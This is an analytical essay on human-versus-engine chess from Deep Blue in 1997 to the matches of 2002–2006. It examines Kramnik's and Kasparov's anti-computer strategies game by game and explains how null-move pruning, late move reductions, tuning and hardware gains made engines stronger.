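Kasparov's preparation made Deep Blue's play in 1997 more of a surprise. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he refused to believe that it could play much better than commercial programs. He also had little to study, because the full machine had played only six tournament games before the rematch, all against him in 1996, and the team had since replaced the chips. During the 1997 match, the team also changed the weights of positional features between games, so a weakness he found in one game could be gone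 by the next.

Playing against his own style probably hurt Kasparov too, though this effect is harder to separate from the others. He was at his best in sharp, active positions. The machine was too, so when he avoided its main strength in game 2, he also gave up his own.

In *How Kasparov lost*, Keene (1997) argued that Kasparov defeated himself because he was overawed by the machine's calculation. This explains the resignation in game 2 well, and perhaps the collapse in game 6, before which he had told his trainers the match was over. It also accounts for the margin, since the match would have ended 3–3 if game 2 had been drawn and the other results had stayed the same. But Kasparov's reaction, where Keene's explanation begins, depended on Deep Blue having played unusually well.

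Six games are weak evidence of which side was stronger. If half of all games are draws, as in 1997, a player loses a six-game match against an equal opponent about 39 per cent of the time. A player rated 100 points above the opponent, who can expect 64 per cent of the points, loses about 9 per cent of the time. Kasparov's defeat is therefore roughly four times as likely if he and Deep Blue were equal as if he was 100 points better, which is some evidence against a clear lead but does not rule one out. The calculation treats the games as independent, but Kasparov wrote that game 2 affected his concentration in all the later ones.

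The match gives firmer evidence about individual positions. One game is enough to show that Deep Blue could beat the world champion from a closed position, so locking the pawns was no longer a reliable defence. It doesn't show how often this would happen, or whether Kasparov would have scored more with his normal openings. Kasparov asked for a rematch of ten games over 20 days, with the logs of ten earlier games to study. According to Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*, the designers refused to commit to one, and he never played Deep Blue again.

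## How far did it carry Kramnik and Kasparov in 2002 and 2003?

After Deep Blue, the strongest opponents a world champion could find were commercial programs running on ordinary processors. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. Kasparov drew two matches in New York in 2003, 3–3 with Deep Junior early in the year and 2–2 with X3D Fritz in November. Together they won four games, lost four and drew ten.

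Kramnik told Greengard (2002), in *Mig talks to Kramnik*, that he had tried anti-computer play in rapid training games and could see "it's not working anymore". The program pushed its pawns, built a centre and then started play on the flank. He decided to play normal chess. ChessBase, whose programmers he was facing, nevertheless credited him with anti-computer chess in the first half of the match. The disagreement is partly about what counts as anti-computer chess, since Kramnik did look for positions that Fritz handled badly but reached them through sound openings that he also played against people.

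### What the rules gave Kramnik

Kasparov had no copy of Deep Blue to practise against in 1997. Kramnik's terms were much better, though accounts of them differ. His match was originally due in October 2001. The organisers said in Laight (2001), *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, that they had sent a copy of the program to Kramnik's assistant in early August and planned to send the final version in September. The attacks of 11 September then delayed the match by a year.

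In ChessBase's *Vladimir Kramnik on Man vs Machine and world championships* (2002), Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase wrote that Kramnik would get the program "a month in advance" of the new date. A day later, ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002) described at least a month of practice against the final version as a precondition of the match. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz 2002*, however, ChessBase had to freeze the code several months before the start. The month is better supported because it comes from one of the parties, writing at the time. Kramnik may have used only part of it. He said afterwards that he had "a few days to see this new program", and Friedel recalls on ChessBase that Kramnik spent a week practising against Fritz in Germany.

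Another rule let Kramnik adjourn after move 56 and analyse overnight with his copy of Fritz, but no game lasted that long. Kasparov thought the conditions so favourable to Kramnik that only a convincing win would be acceptable.

Kramnik could not use his early access to rehearse whole games because, as Wüllenweber explained, small random factors such as the amount of memory for stored positions would make the program vary its moves. The frozen code mattered more, because the Fritz team could not fix a weakness he found. Under the 2001 terms, the team could only change which stored opening lines the program preferred, and add at most ten plies to the opening book between games.

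### Four games with early queen exchanges

Deep Fritz ran on eight processors and searched about three million positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue. Kramnik still considered it the stronger player, because when he ran it on a laptop through Deep Blue's 1997 games, it suggested better moves in almost every position. Kasparov said the claim could not be verified.

The moves of the eight games show how long the queens stayed on the board.

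| Game | White | Queens exchanged by | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fritz | Move 8 | 28 moves | Draw |
| 2 | Kramnik | Move 8 | 56 moves | Kramnik won |
| 3 | Fritz | Move 9 | 51 moves | Kramnik won |
| 4 | Kramnik | Move 19 | 41 moves | Draw |
| 5 | Fritz | Never | 35 moves | Fritz won |
| 6 | Kramnik | Move 33 | 34 moves | Fritz won |
| 7 | Fritz | Never | 28 moves | Draw |
| 8 | Kramnik | Never | 21 moves | Draw |

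In game 1 Kramnik chose the Berlin Defence, which he had used successfully against Kasparov in 2000. Fritz, playing White, reached an ending with effectively an extra pawn on the kingside, but Black's pawns on e6 and g6 guarded the squares White's king needed to get through. According to ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002), Fritz did not recognise the blockade, and the Fritz team could not correct this during the match.

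Fritz made its strangest move in game 2. Kramnik's knight on b3 was attacking a bishop on c5, and Fritz returned the bishop to its starting square with 12...Bf8. ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002) explains that Fritz rated a knight retreat as White's best reply. Fritz would then have repeated its move and taken a draw. Like any minimax engine, it predicted that its opponent would play the move its own evaluation formula rated best, but Kramnik did not intend to retreat.

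Kramnik played 13.a4 instead, and Fritz pushed its b-pawn to b4. After that, no black pawn could drive a white knight from c4 or c5, and Kramnik's knights used both squares. Fritz defended with 27...Bc4+ and a knight check, which Kramnik admitted he had never imagined. When the complications ended on move 34, each side had a rook and six pawns, but Kramnik's king and rook were much more active. He won a pawn on move 49, and the Fritz team resigned seven moves later, by which point he could force the exchange of the last rooks.

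Fritz came out of the opening of game 3 with a comfortable position, but the queens had again been exchanged. Kramnik spent more than half an hour on 18...Nb4, which led to the exchange of his knight for a bishop. He already believed he was winning by Fritz's next move, 19.a3, according to ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002). Fritz then put a knight on f6 and let Kramnik exchange it. The pawn that recaptured there was cut off from the others, and Kramnik took it on move 28. He exchanged the rooks and won the bishop ending. ChessBase thought both defeats showed Fritz's lack of long-range planning in endings.

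ChessBase's *Fritz Tries a New Twist and Earns a Draw in Game 4* (2002) describes the positions in Kramnik's two wins as closed, but that does not fit game 2, where neither side had a pawn on the c- or d-file after move 8. Exchanging queens had removed most of the tactics and left Fritz with decisions whose results lay far beyond its search, so Kramnik did not need to lock the centre. The two wins are good evidence for trading queens against an engine, at least when the player is as strong in endings as Kramnik.

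For game 4, the Fritz team chose a line that opened the position. Kramnik still exchanged queens and got an advantage, but Fritz drew. Kramnik led the match 3–1 at the halfway point.

### The Fritz team keeps the queens on

Fritz's author Frans Morsch, operator Mathias Feist and opening-book writer Alex Kure used the two rest days that followed to choose openings that would keep the queens on the board. Before a game, with the arbiter watching, Kure could select the lines Fritz would play.

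The new choice worked immediately. In game 5 Kramnik kept simplifying and exchanged all the rooks by move 22, but the queens remained. Fritz won a pawn, and Kramnik faced a long defence with a queen, a knight and three pawns against a queen, a knight and four. According to ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002), the position was a draw with best play. Kramnik had 15 minutes to make six moves before the players received extra time.

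Kramnik played 34...Qc4, which attacked White's knight on c8 and offered to exchange queens. Fritz replied 35.Ne7+, moving the knight to safety with check. Once Black's king moved, White's queen could take the undefended black knight on e5, so Kramnik resigned at once. He had considered 34...Qc4 earlier and rejected it, then came back to it after forgetting why.

Kramnik lost Game 6 in a different way. Fritz had a position that did not suit it, but most of the pieces were still on the board. Kramnik thought for 42 minutes on move 17 and two moves later gave up a knight with 19.Nxf7 to drive Black's king into the open. He later told Greengard that he had thought "let's have some fun, I'm in the lead", and added that the sacrifice would have worked very well against most people.

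Kramnik's attack drove Black's king as far as h6. He had planned to finish with 27.Qe6+ Nf6 28.f4, but just before playing it he noticed 28...Bh4, the only defence, which would have won for Black. ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002) reports that Fritz had found 28...Bh4 much earlier in its search. Kramnik had to change plans with 15 minutes left. His attack failed, and he resigned on move 34.

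Kramnik may have resigned too soon, as Kasparov had against Deep Blue. ChessBase's *Did Mig find a draw for Kramnik in game six?* (2002) reports Greengard's analysis of the final position. Black would have a new queen, a knight and a passed pawn against two rooks, but the rooks could probably keep checking the exposed king. After the match Kramnik maintained that the position was objectively lost, but he conceded that a computer might not find the win because it would not understand the fortress.

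Both remaining games were short draws. In game 7 the centre locked, with the last capture on move 16, but Kramnik did not try to exploit the locked position. In game 8 he invited one of the sharpest lines in chess, but Fritz's opening book avoided it. He reached a position he would have liked against any human, but said that a computer "doesn't care about your activity". The prize money gave him no special reason for caution. By the figures in Newborn (2011), *2002*, he received $800,000 for drawing the match, and winning would have added as much as losing would have cost.

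Kramnik scored three points from the four games in which the players exchanged queens by move 19, and one point from the other four. He had White twice in each group, so colour does not explain the difference. But eight games are a small sample, and a blunder decided one of them and an unforced sacrifice another. Kramnik said both that he had had his good days early and that he was not getting the openings he wanted in the second half.

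When asked whether Fritz was really a 2800 player, he said that it was on average, but that in some positions it played at 3000 and no human could beat it. The team could not make Fritz stronger between games, but they could choose openings that suited it better.

### Kasparov attacks Deep Junior

The rules helped Kasparov less three months later. Under the terms in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003), he received the version of Deep Junior from its last official competition or from six months before the match, whichever was newer. The programmers could change anything between games, so a weakness he found in practice might no longer exist.

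Kasparov mostly played his normal chess. In game 1 he pushed his g-pawn two squares on move 7, an aggressive move that opens lines, and won in 27 moves. *Dawn* noted that he had dropped the cautious strategy of 1997. He did keep the old rule of getting the program out of its opening book early. ChessBase's *Kasparov ganó en 27* (2003) reports that his preparation had uncovered a flaw in how Junior's book handled different move orders, and that the program was out of book by move 9.

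The other games went less smoothly.

- **Game 2:** Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and took the initiative, but spoiled his chance with a hasty queen check on move 25. The game was a draw.
- **Game 3:** He pushed the g-pawn again, this time as a sacrifice, and attacked. He ran short of time, passed up a certain draw and lost. ChessBase's *Deep Junior strikes back* called this exactly how grandmasters usually lose to programs.
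- **Game 4:** This was the one game in which he closed the position. Junior broke through on the queenside, and he had to find a way into a drawn rook ending.
- **Game 5:** On move 10 Junior sacrificed a bishop on h2 for an attack on Kasparov's king. Nobody knew whether it was sound, and he forced a draw by repetition rather than find out.
- **Game 6:** He chose his favourite Sicilian, stood slightly better, and agreed a draw on move 28.

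Most commentators expected Kasparov to play on in the last game. ChessBase reports that he told the press his top priority had been not to lose, and the memory of his last game against Deep Blue seems to have influenced him. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) gives all six games. They are weak evidence for or against closed play, because Kasparov tried it only once. But they show that he could still get good positions against a leading program by playing openly, though turning them into wins remained difficult. This supports his 1997 conclusion that no special strategy was needed.

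### A locked board against X3D Fritz

In November Kasparov, wearing special glasses that showed the board in three dimensions, played Fritz running on four processors. In game 1 he again pushed his g-pawn and won a rook for a bishop and a pawn, but the program exposed his king and drew by perpetual check.

For game 2 Kasparov borrowed Kramnik's Berlin Defence. The Fritz team was ready with 4.d3, which avoids the early queen exchange, but Kasparov still got a closed position. Schulz (2003), in *(1) Fritz X3D*, compared the position to the King's Indian, in which computers had traditionally done badly. Nigel Short, a former world title challenger, wrote that the program shuffled around aimlessly and waited for a blunder.

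The blunder came on move 32, when Kasparov was short of time. His rook on f7 and bishop on h6 were both defending his other rook on f8. He moved the f7 rook to g7, where it no longer guarded f8 and also blocked the bishop. Fritz took a pawn with 33.Rxe5, and Kasparov's recapture with the d-pawn opened the diagonal from Fritz's queen to the rook on f8. Kasparov resigned seven moves after the blunder.

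Kasparov needed a win in game 3, which became the clearest example of anti-computer play in any of these matches. After Fritz played 5...a6, he closed the queenside at once with 6.c5. Short (2003), in *The Sunday chess column*, considered this a good move against anyone and an excellent one against a computer. Fritz then helped to lock the centre by pushing its e-pawn to e4. After 12.b6, neither side had captured anything, and White's pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 stood directly in front of Black's on b7, c6, d5 and e4, so none of the eight could advance.

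White's simple plan was to bring a knight to b3, take the pawn on a5, and then advance the a-pawn. Black could not prevent this and needed counterplay on the other side, by pushing the f-pawn to f5 and f4. Paul Keres had won as Black from almost the same position in the 1948 world championship, so Black was not necessarily lost. Short thought that a person would easily have found the f-pawn plan, and that the result would still have been open.

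Fritz never moved its f-pawn. After 10...e4 it made only one more pawn move, a capture on a6. Otherwise it moved its pieces, often back to where they had come from.

| Black piece | Squares it visited from move 11 |
|---|---|
| King, after castling | g8, h8, g8, h8 |
| Dark-squared bishop | f8, e7, d6, e7, h4, g5, h6 |
| Light-squared bishop | c8, e6, d7, c8, b7 |
| King's knight | f6, d7, f6, e8, f6 |
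| Queen's knight | d7, b8, d7, f8, g6, e7 |

The second bishop move set a trap. If White had taken the bishop on d6 with a pawn, a black knight would have captured on b6 and trapped White's queen. Any strong player would notice this, and Kasparov ignored the bishop. Fritz then moved the bishop back to e7, having lost two moves when it urgently needed time.

Kasparov took the a5 pawn on move 16, the first capture of the game. The next came on Black's 29th move, after 26 plies without a capture. He used many of those moves to rule out tactics. He played a pawn to a3 to prevent a knight sacrifice, moved his queen to d2 to guard the e3 pawn, and walked his king from e1 to b2, behind its own advanced pawns. Mueller (2003) wrote in *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)*, "Secure everything! Allow no tactic!" Kasparov's a-pawn reached a6 on move 29 and broke up Black's queenside. He then brought his knights and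 rooks over, won a pawn on a6, and was ready to double his rooks on the open a-file when the Fritz team resigned on move 45.

Fritz's score barely reflected how bad its position was. Mueller was surprised that the program did not rate its position much worse even after losing the a5 pawn. When the team resigned, Fritz put White only about a pawn and a half ahead, according to ChessBase. White was one pawn up in material, so Fritz was valuing everything else at about half a pawn, including a protected passed pawn two squares from becoming a queen.

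ChessBase gives a sample line in which White exchanges all the rooks and Black can no longer stop that pawn. The line takes 16 plies, and the pawn would queen only after that. This is well beyond the roughly 11 plies estimated for Deep Fritz in 2002, although some of the moves are captures, which an engine might have searched more deeply. A much deeper search might have found the loss by the end, but the time to push the f-pawn was about 25 moves earlier.

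Mueller wondered whether the programmers had stopped Fritz from weakening the pawns in front of its king. This is only a guess, but it would explain much of Fritz's play. An evaluation function that deducts points for moving those pawns usually protects the king. In this position it would also have ruled out Black's only active plan, because the immediate deduction would have outweighed an attack too slow to appear in the search.

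Kasparov had no chance to repeat the game. Fritz had White in game 4, and its team prepared a specific line beginning with 1.d4, although computers nearly always played 1.e4 against people (Greengard 2003, *(1) X3D Fritz*). The players exchanged most of the pieces and agreed a draw on move 27.

### How the wins and losses came about

Three of the four human wins were slow, taking 56, 51 and 45 moves. The programs lost those games because they had no useful plan, not because they overlooked a short combination. In the fourth, Kasparov's first game against Deep Junior, opening preparation gave him a strong attack. Early queen exchanges helped Kramnik by reducing the tactics. Kasparov kept the queens on throughout his game against X3D Fritz and reduced the tactics by blocking the pawns instead.

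All four losses ended between moves 34 and 39, with the human running low on time just before the players would have received more at move 40. Kramnik's 34...Qc4 and Kasparov's rook move to g7 were simple oversights. Each allowed a three-ply winning sequence that even the programs of 1974, which searched five plies, could have found. In the other two losses, Kramnik and Kasparov gave up material to attack, and the programs defended better than a person would have.

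A player who avoided such attacks could still lose to a single oversight, as Kasparov did from a closed position in November. Kramnik said that against a computer the game is over if you lose concentration for one moment. Slow play made it harder to stay focused, since the player had to concentrate for 50 moves instead of 30.

The programs also had more ways to reach positions that suited them. Kramnik's wins depended on Fritz entering lines with an early queen exchange, and Kasparov's locked game began with a doubtful move by Black on move 5. After such a defeat, the program's team could choose another opening, even when it could not change the rest of the program, but a human who made a three-ply oversight had no similar way to prevent the next one.

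The overall score of 9–9 suggests that the two sides were about equal, but it is only a rough measure. With this many draws, luck typically shifts an 18-game total by about 1.4 points, or roughly 55 rating points. The total also combines results from two players and three programs. Kramnik thought that a person at his best could expect to win one or two games in a match like the one in Bahrain, or perhaps three with a lot of luck. In 2006 he played Deep Fritz again and lost 2–4.

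## Why did anti-computer play stop winning?

Grandmasters won two of the 36 games they played against leading engines in four well-known contests between October 2004 and December 2006. Kramnik and Kasparov had won four of 18 games in their drawn matches of 2002 and 2003. The last column of the table gives the rating gap that would predict each score.

| Contest | Human side | Engines' score | Human wins | Draws | Engines' lead in rating points |
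|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbao, October 2004 | Karjakin, Ponomariov, Topalov | 8½–3½ | 1 | 5 | 154 |
| London, June 2005 | Adams | 5½–½ | 0 | 1 | 417 |
| Bilbao, November 2005 | Kasimdzhanov, Khalifman, Ponomariov | 8–4 | 1 | 6 | 120 |
| Bonn, November–December 2006 | Kramnik | 4–2 | 0 | 4 | 120 |

The engines in Bilbao were Hydra, Fritz and Junior. In 2004 Fritz ran on a notebook computer and scored 3½ points from four games, as many as Hydra, which had 16 processors. Sergey Karjakin, the lowest-rated of the three grandmasters, beat Deep Junior. A year later Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. His win is the last known by a human against a leading engine at normal tournament speed.

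Michael Adams was ranked seventh in the world when he lost a match to Hydra, a machine with purpose-built chess processors. Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, calls it perhaps the first major match in which an engine crushed a top grandmaster. Critics said Adams had prepared less thoroughly than Kasparov and Kramnik, but he does not seem to have played badly. Regan estimates playing strength by comparing a player's moves with a strong engine's choices. This method puts Adams at 2825, plus or minus 175, for the match and Hydra at 3160.

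Kramnik's match in Bonn is the best test of anti-computer play, because he aimed for slow positional play in the first five games. He drew four of them, and some commentators thought he had missed a win in the first. In game 2 he had an even position but overlooked that the engine could checkmate him on its next move. A draw in that game would have left the match level before the last game. Because he now needed a win to tie the match, he chose the sharp Sicilian Defence and lost badly. Slow play still usually kept him from losing, but it no longer won games.

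The score alone is weak evidence that Fritz had improved since 2002. Regan's method gives Fritz a rating of 2985 for Bonn (2006) and 3055 for Bahrain (2002), each with a margin of about 150 points. In *Computer chess*, Van den Herik (2018) nevertheless treats the 2006 result as settling whether an ordinary computer could be stronger than the world champion.

By 2009 a mobile phone was powerful enough to beat strong players. Pocket Fritz 4, running on a phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires that year with nine wins and a draw. Its performance rating was 2898, against opponents averaging about 2390. Its engine was HIARCS 13, a successor of the program that van der Wiel had beaten in The Hague in 1995.

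By then, some grandmasters had begun to play engines that gave them a head start. Jaan Ehlvest lost to Rybka in 2007 even though Rybka started each game a pawn short. Vadim Milov, rated 2705, did better in 2008. He won a short match in which he had an extra pawn and the first move, and another in which Rybka started behind by the difference in value between a rook and a bishop or knight. He scored half a point in two games without a head start.

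### What faster machines can explain

Between the two Kramnik matches, Fritz's search speed rose from about 3.5 million positions a second to 8 million. By the earlier depth estimate, d ≈ ln N / ln b, this adds ln(8 / 3.5) / ln 6, or just under half a ply. At Thompson's figure of 200 rating points per ply for Belle, that would add about 90 points, though probably less at these depths. But an engine would see a slow attack coming only about a quarter of a move earlier.

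Over decades, the gains from hardware were much larger. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares engines from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with about 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power account for 88 per cent of the variation in strength. But programmers were also improving their software over those years, so some of the 242 points came from better software.

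Engines also improved steadily. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), the best engine's rating rose in almost a straight line from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011, or roughly 38 points a year. If anti-computer play gave a grandmaster an extra 100 points, it delayed the engines' lead by less than three years.

Speed cannot explain the phone's results, however. Pocket Fritz searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue averaged over 6,000 times as many in its longer searches against Kasparov. In three minutes Pocket Fritz could examine about 3.6 million positions, which at b = 6 gives a depth of 8.4 plies. An engine with that depth and an evaluation function from the 1980s would not have scored 9½ out of 10 against masters and grandmasters.

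### Letting the opponent move twice

Alpha-beta search skips only moves that provably cannot change its result. Engines after Deep Blue searched much deeper by also skipping moves that probably would not change it.

Marsland writes that Blitz, the forerunner of Cray Blitz, originally used a quick evaluation to discard some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. Its programmers abandoned the method when they had a faster computer. The later pruning techniques were safer because they tested a line with a shallow search before giving up on it.

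One of these was null-move pruning. Suppose an engine playing White has already found a move worth +0.3. It then tries another move, which loses a knight for a pawn, and follows the line to a position where Black is to move and is two points ahead. The engine only has to determine whether White can get back above +0.3, not calculate an exact score for the position.

1. The engine lets Black pass, so that White moves twice in a row.
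2. It searches White's possibilities two or three plies less deeply than it would after a real move by Black.
3. If White still cannot get above +0.3, the engine assumes that Black would do at least as well with a real move, and drops the line.
4. If White can get above +0.3, perhaps because the extra move wins Black's queen, the engine searches Black's real moves in the normal way.

At b = 6, the test takes 1/36 as much computation as searching one real move if the search is reduced by two plies, and 1/216 as much if it is reduced by three. *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) recommends a reduction of three plies in the upper part of the tree and two near the bottom, where a larger reduction would leave too little search to catch tactics.

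The method assumes that moving is always better than passing. This is false in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the position worse. An engine may then drop a line because Black stands well after passing, although Black would lose after any legal move. Zugzwang mostly occurs in endings, where programmers could switch the method off. In a closed middlegame, some piece can usually move back and forth without harm.

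*Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) describes another safeguard. Before dropping a line based on a null-move search, the engine checks it with a shallower search of the real moves. On middlegame positions, this version with a three-ply reduction examined fewer positions than the standard method with a two-ply reduction and solved more tactical problems on average.

Van den Herik writes that Herbert Simon and George Baylor had already used the null move in their program Mater III to check for mate in one move, and that Don Beal introduced it into the quiescence search in 1987. In 1993 Frans Morsch suggested applying it repeatedly throughout the tree, and Chrilly Donninger developed the idea in an influential article. Morsch also wrote Fritz, which beat Kramnik, and Donninger led the team that built Hydra, which beat Adams.

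### Spending less time on unlikely moves

Null moves save work where one side is already doing well enough. The engine uses late move reductions to save work where it would otherwise have to try every move. It ranks the moves using results from the previous, shallower search, then searches the first few to full depth and the others several plies less deeply. If one of the others scores unexpectedly well, the engine searches that move again to full depth.

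Suppose there are 35 legal moves and the engine searches four fully and 31 with a reduction of three plies. At b = 6, each reduced search costs 1/216 of a full one, so the total is

4 + 31/216 ≈ 4.1

full searches instead of 35. With good move ordering, alpha-beta has to try every move only at alternate plies, which is why its effective branching factor is about the square root of the number of moves. The square root of 35 is 5.9, and the square root of 4.1 is 2.0. Regan's version of the argument brings b slightly below 2.

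The table shows what a smaller b does to nominal depth, with three minutes for each move.

| Engine | Positions searched | b = 6 | b = 4 | b = 3 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 | 3.6 million | 8.4 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 21.8 |
| Deep Fritz, 2002 | 630 million | 11.3 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 29.2 |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | 1.4 billion | 11.8 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| Hydra, 2005 | 27 billion | 13.4 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 34.7 |

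At Deep Fritz's 2002 speed, cutting the effective branching factor b from 6 to 2 increases the search depth from about 11 plies to about 29. Reaching that depth with b = 6 would take a machine roughly 90 trillion times as fast. The phone at b = 3 searches slightly deeper than Hydra would at b = 6.

Real engines fell between these columns. Hydra, the machine that beat Adams, searched about 150 million positions a second, close to Deep Blue's speed. It averaged about 18 plies, rather than 29, while Deep Blue reached 12. These depths imply a b of about 3.8 for Hydra and 7.3 for Deep Blue, which spent much of its time on extensions.

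Robert Hyatt compared two versions of his program Crafty, the successor of Cray Blitz. Posting as bob in *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, he gave the same position to version 10.18, which had played in 1996, and version 23.4, from about 2010. The old version searched 25.8 million positions to reach depth 12, and the new one searched 38.5 million to reach depth 19. These figures correspond to an effective branching factor (b) of 4.1 for the old version and 2.5 for the new one. But Hyatt warned that the plies were "nowhere near equivalent", since the new version searched many lines much less fully.

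### How much of the extra depth reaches a slow attack?

The warning matters most in closed positions. An engine that uses late move reductions searches the moves it ranks low to a shallower depth, and the quiet preparatory moves of a slow attack are likely to be among them.

In the earlier example, Black needed eight quiet moves to prepare an attack that won a rook at ply 22. If the engine reduces the search by two plies after each of these moves, they use up 16 extra plies. The line then needs a nominal depth of about 38, so a 29-ply search can miss it.

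With m preparatory moves left, the engine finds the loss once

2m + 6 + 2m ≤ 30

where the second 2m is the cost of the reductions and 30 allows for a final capture just after the 29-ply search. The largest possible m is 6. White then has seven moves before Black opens the file, compared with four for an engine that searches every line to 11 plies. If White's pieces need five moves to organise a defence, the discovery now comes in time.

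An engine with selective search can therefore waste more than half its extra depth on such a plan and still save the game. This calculation assumes that the engine keeps ranking the preparatory moves low. If its evaluation function scores Black higher for moving pieces towards the king, the engine will reduce its search depth less for those moves.

Tests of pawn play also provide some direct evidence. The commercial programs of 1987 to 1991 found only three to five of the 12 pawn levers in the Bratko–Kopec test. Regan ran Stockfish 8, which still had a hand-written evaluation function, on the position that Bratko and Kopec had considered hardest. It settled on the right move at depth 26, within 20 seconds on an eight-year-old PC. With an effective branching factor of 6, Hydra would have needed about 36,000 years to search that deep. One position proves little, but this one required the kind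 of decision that search had been least able to help with.

The reductions also caused mistakes, and were probably why Rybka failed to recommend the pawn sacrifice 1.g4 even at 30 plies. Regan points out that an engine using them is fully reliable only to some depth below its nominal one. But while any opponent could see that the pawns were locked, few could know which moves the engine was searching less deeply.

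### Better scores for quiet positions

In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) considers evaluation the long-standing weakness of engines and gives very closed positions as the typical example. The weakness was hard to fix because strong players often could not explain their judgement. Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with one of the engine's bad positional moves. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that", which gave Meyer-Kahlen no rule to program.

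Where programmers did find a rule, a small change in scoring could replace a lot of searching. In the eight-move attack, the engine preferred an active move scored at +0.3 to a defensive move scored at +0.2. Its 11-ply search included Black's first five preparatory moves, so Black's knight and rook could already be near the king when the search ended. Suppose the programmer deducts a tenth of a pawn for each enemy piece near the king. The active move falls to +0.1, and the defensive move stays at +0.2 if it keeps those pieces away. The engine then defends in time, without searching the ten extra plies needed to see the loss of the rook.

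Regan lists both parts of this judgement, the pawns sheltering the king and the closeness of attackers and defenders, among the standard evaluation terms of later engines. These engines also adjusted the value of pawns to the position, so a passed pawn gained value as it advanced.

Compensation for material depends partly on the basic piece values. Shannon gave a knight 3 points, while later engines used between 3 and 3.5. In the earlier exchange of a rook for a knight and a pawn, Shannon's values left White half a point ahead after counting Black's extra mobility. With the knight at 3.5, the same position scores zero, so the engine no longer has a material reason to accept the trade. A small bonus for the knight's secure central square would lead the engine to avoid it.

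Most of these ideas were old. One programmer in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software* said he had been scoring races between passed pawns in the 1970s and asked which new technique since 1995 had made a big difference. By the 2000s, however, programmers had become able to measure whether a particular weight helped.

### Tuning by playing thousands of games

To test a weight, a programmer can play the changed version against the old one, or against a fixed group of opponents, and keep the change if it scores better. The difficulty is luck. When two versions are nearly equal and draw about 22 per cent of their games, as in Hyatt's tests, the 95 per cent margin of error after n games is roughly

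600 / √n rating points

The margin of error is 60 Elo points after 100 games, so a programmer could easily keep a harmful change or reject a useful one. It falls to about 3.5 points after 30,000 games.

Hyatt ran matches of that length on a cluster of computers. In his rating list, Crafty 23.4 is rated only ten points above version 23.3. No programmer in the 1980s could have detected such a gain from a few dozen tournament games, but ten such gains add up to 100 points.

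By 2014, developers generally tuned engines automatically. ChessBase's *Komodo 8 bringing creativity back to chess* presents Komodo as an exception because its makers combined automatic tuning with a grandmaster's judgement. Komodo also used more extensions than its rivals and played better as a result, although it showed a slightly lower average depth.

Changes usually pass this kind of testing if they help in the average game. If one test game in a hundred has a locked centre, a change that adds 100 points in those games adds about one point overall, which is too small to detect even with 30,000 games. Tuning therefore explains the general rise in strength better than it explains progress in closed positions. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura still beat Rybka online from a closed position by waiting until it damaged its own position to avoid a draw.

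### Keeping the centre open

Programmers could also use the opening book to avoid closed positions. The book's writer can favor lines that exchange the central pawns and remove lines that lock them. In Bahrain, the Fritz team had similarly used the book to keep the queens on the board. Hydra's team hired a grandmaster, Christopher Lutz, to write a new book after the machine lost a game from the opening in April 2004. Kramnik received his practice copy of Fritz in October 2006, but the version he faced in Bonn had an updated book.

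Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, judges that opening books have little influence on games between engines, and suspects that this influence shrank as engines improved. Books probably mattered more against a person aiming for one particular kind of position, but they could not always prevent it, because the opponent chose half of the opening moves and could leave the stored lines early. Programmers also patched specific weaknesses, such as accepting sacrifices offered as bait too readily.

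Another fix eliminated the horizon effect in simple endings. Programmers computed the exact result of every position with up to five pieces, including kings and pawns, and stored the results in tables. When an engine's search reached one of these positions, it could look up the result instead of estimating it. The rules of the 2006 match limited Fritz to five-piece tables, although complete six-piece tables existed. Even six-piece tables could not have helped Fritz in Kramnik's slow endings in Bahrain, because far more pieces were on the board when the important decisions were made.

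### Dividing the credit

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* describes two ways to measure how much of the engines' progress came from hardware and how much from software. One is to run a new engine on an old computer and see how little computing power it needs to beat an old engine. The other is to run the old engine on a new computer and give it more computing power until it keeps up with the new engine. The two methods give different answers because programmers design an engine for the machines they expect it to run on.

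Hyatt tried a version of the second approach. He ran both versions of Crafty on the same modern hardware, for 30,000 games each, and the new one was about 360 points stronger. He estimated that hardware had become about 1,500 times faster since 1995, which is 10.6 doublings. Hardware and software would have contributed equally if each doubling added about 34 points. Hyatt believed that each doubling added more, so he attributed most of the improvement to hardware. Don Dailey, the programmer of Cilkchess, took the same figures to mean that software had contributed more.

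Hippke's test of Rebel 6, a successor of a program that had played in the early Aegon tournaments, helps to narrow this down. Rebel was rated 2415 on a 1994 PC. On a modern machine, which searched about 200 times as many positions per move, it gained only 274 points, or 36 per doubling of positions searched. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, it drew 18 and won none. The next table compares the results. Its range for Crafty's hardware uses Rebel's 36 points per doubling at the low end and the earlier estimate of 77 at the high end.

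| Comparison | Points from hardware | Points from software |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 to about 2010 | about 380 to 810 | 360 |
| Rebel 6 on a 1994 PC to Stockfish 13 on a 2020 PC | 274 | 941 |
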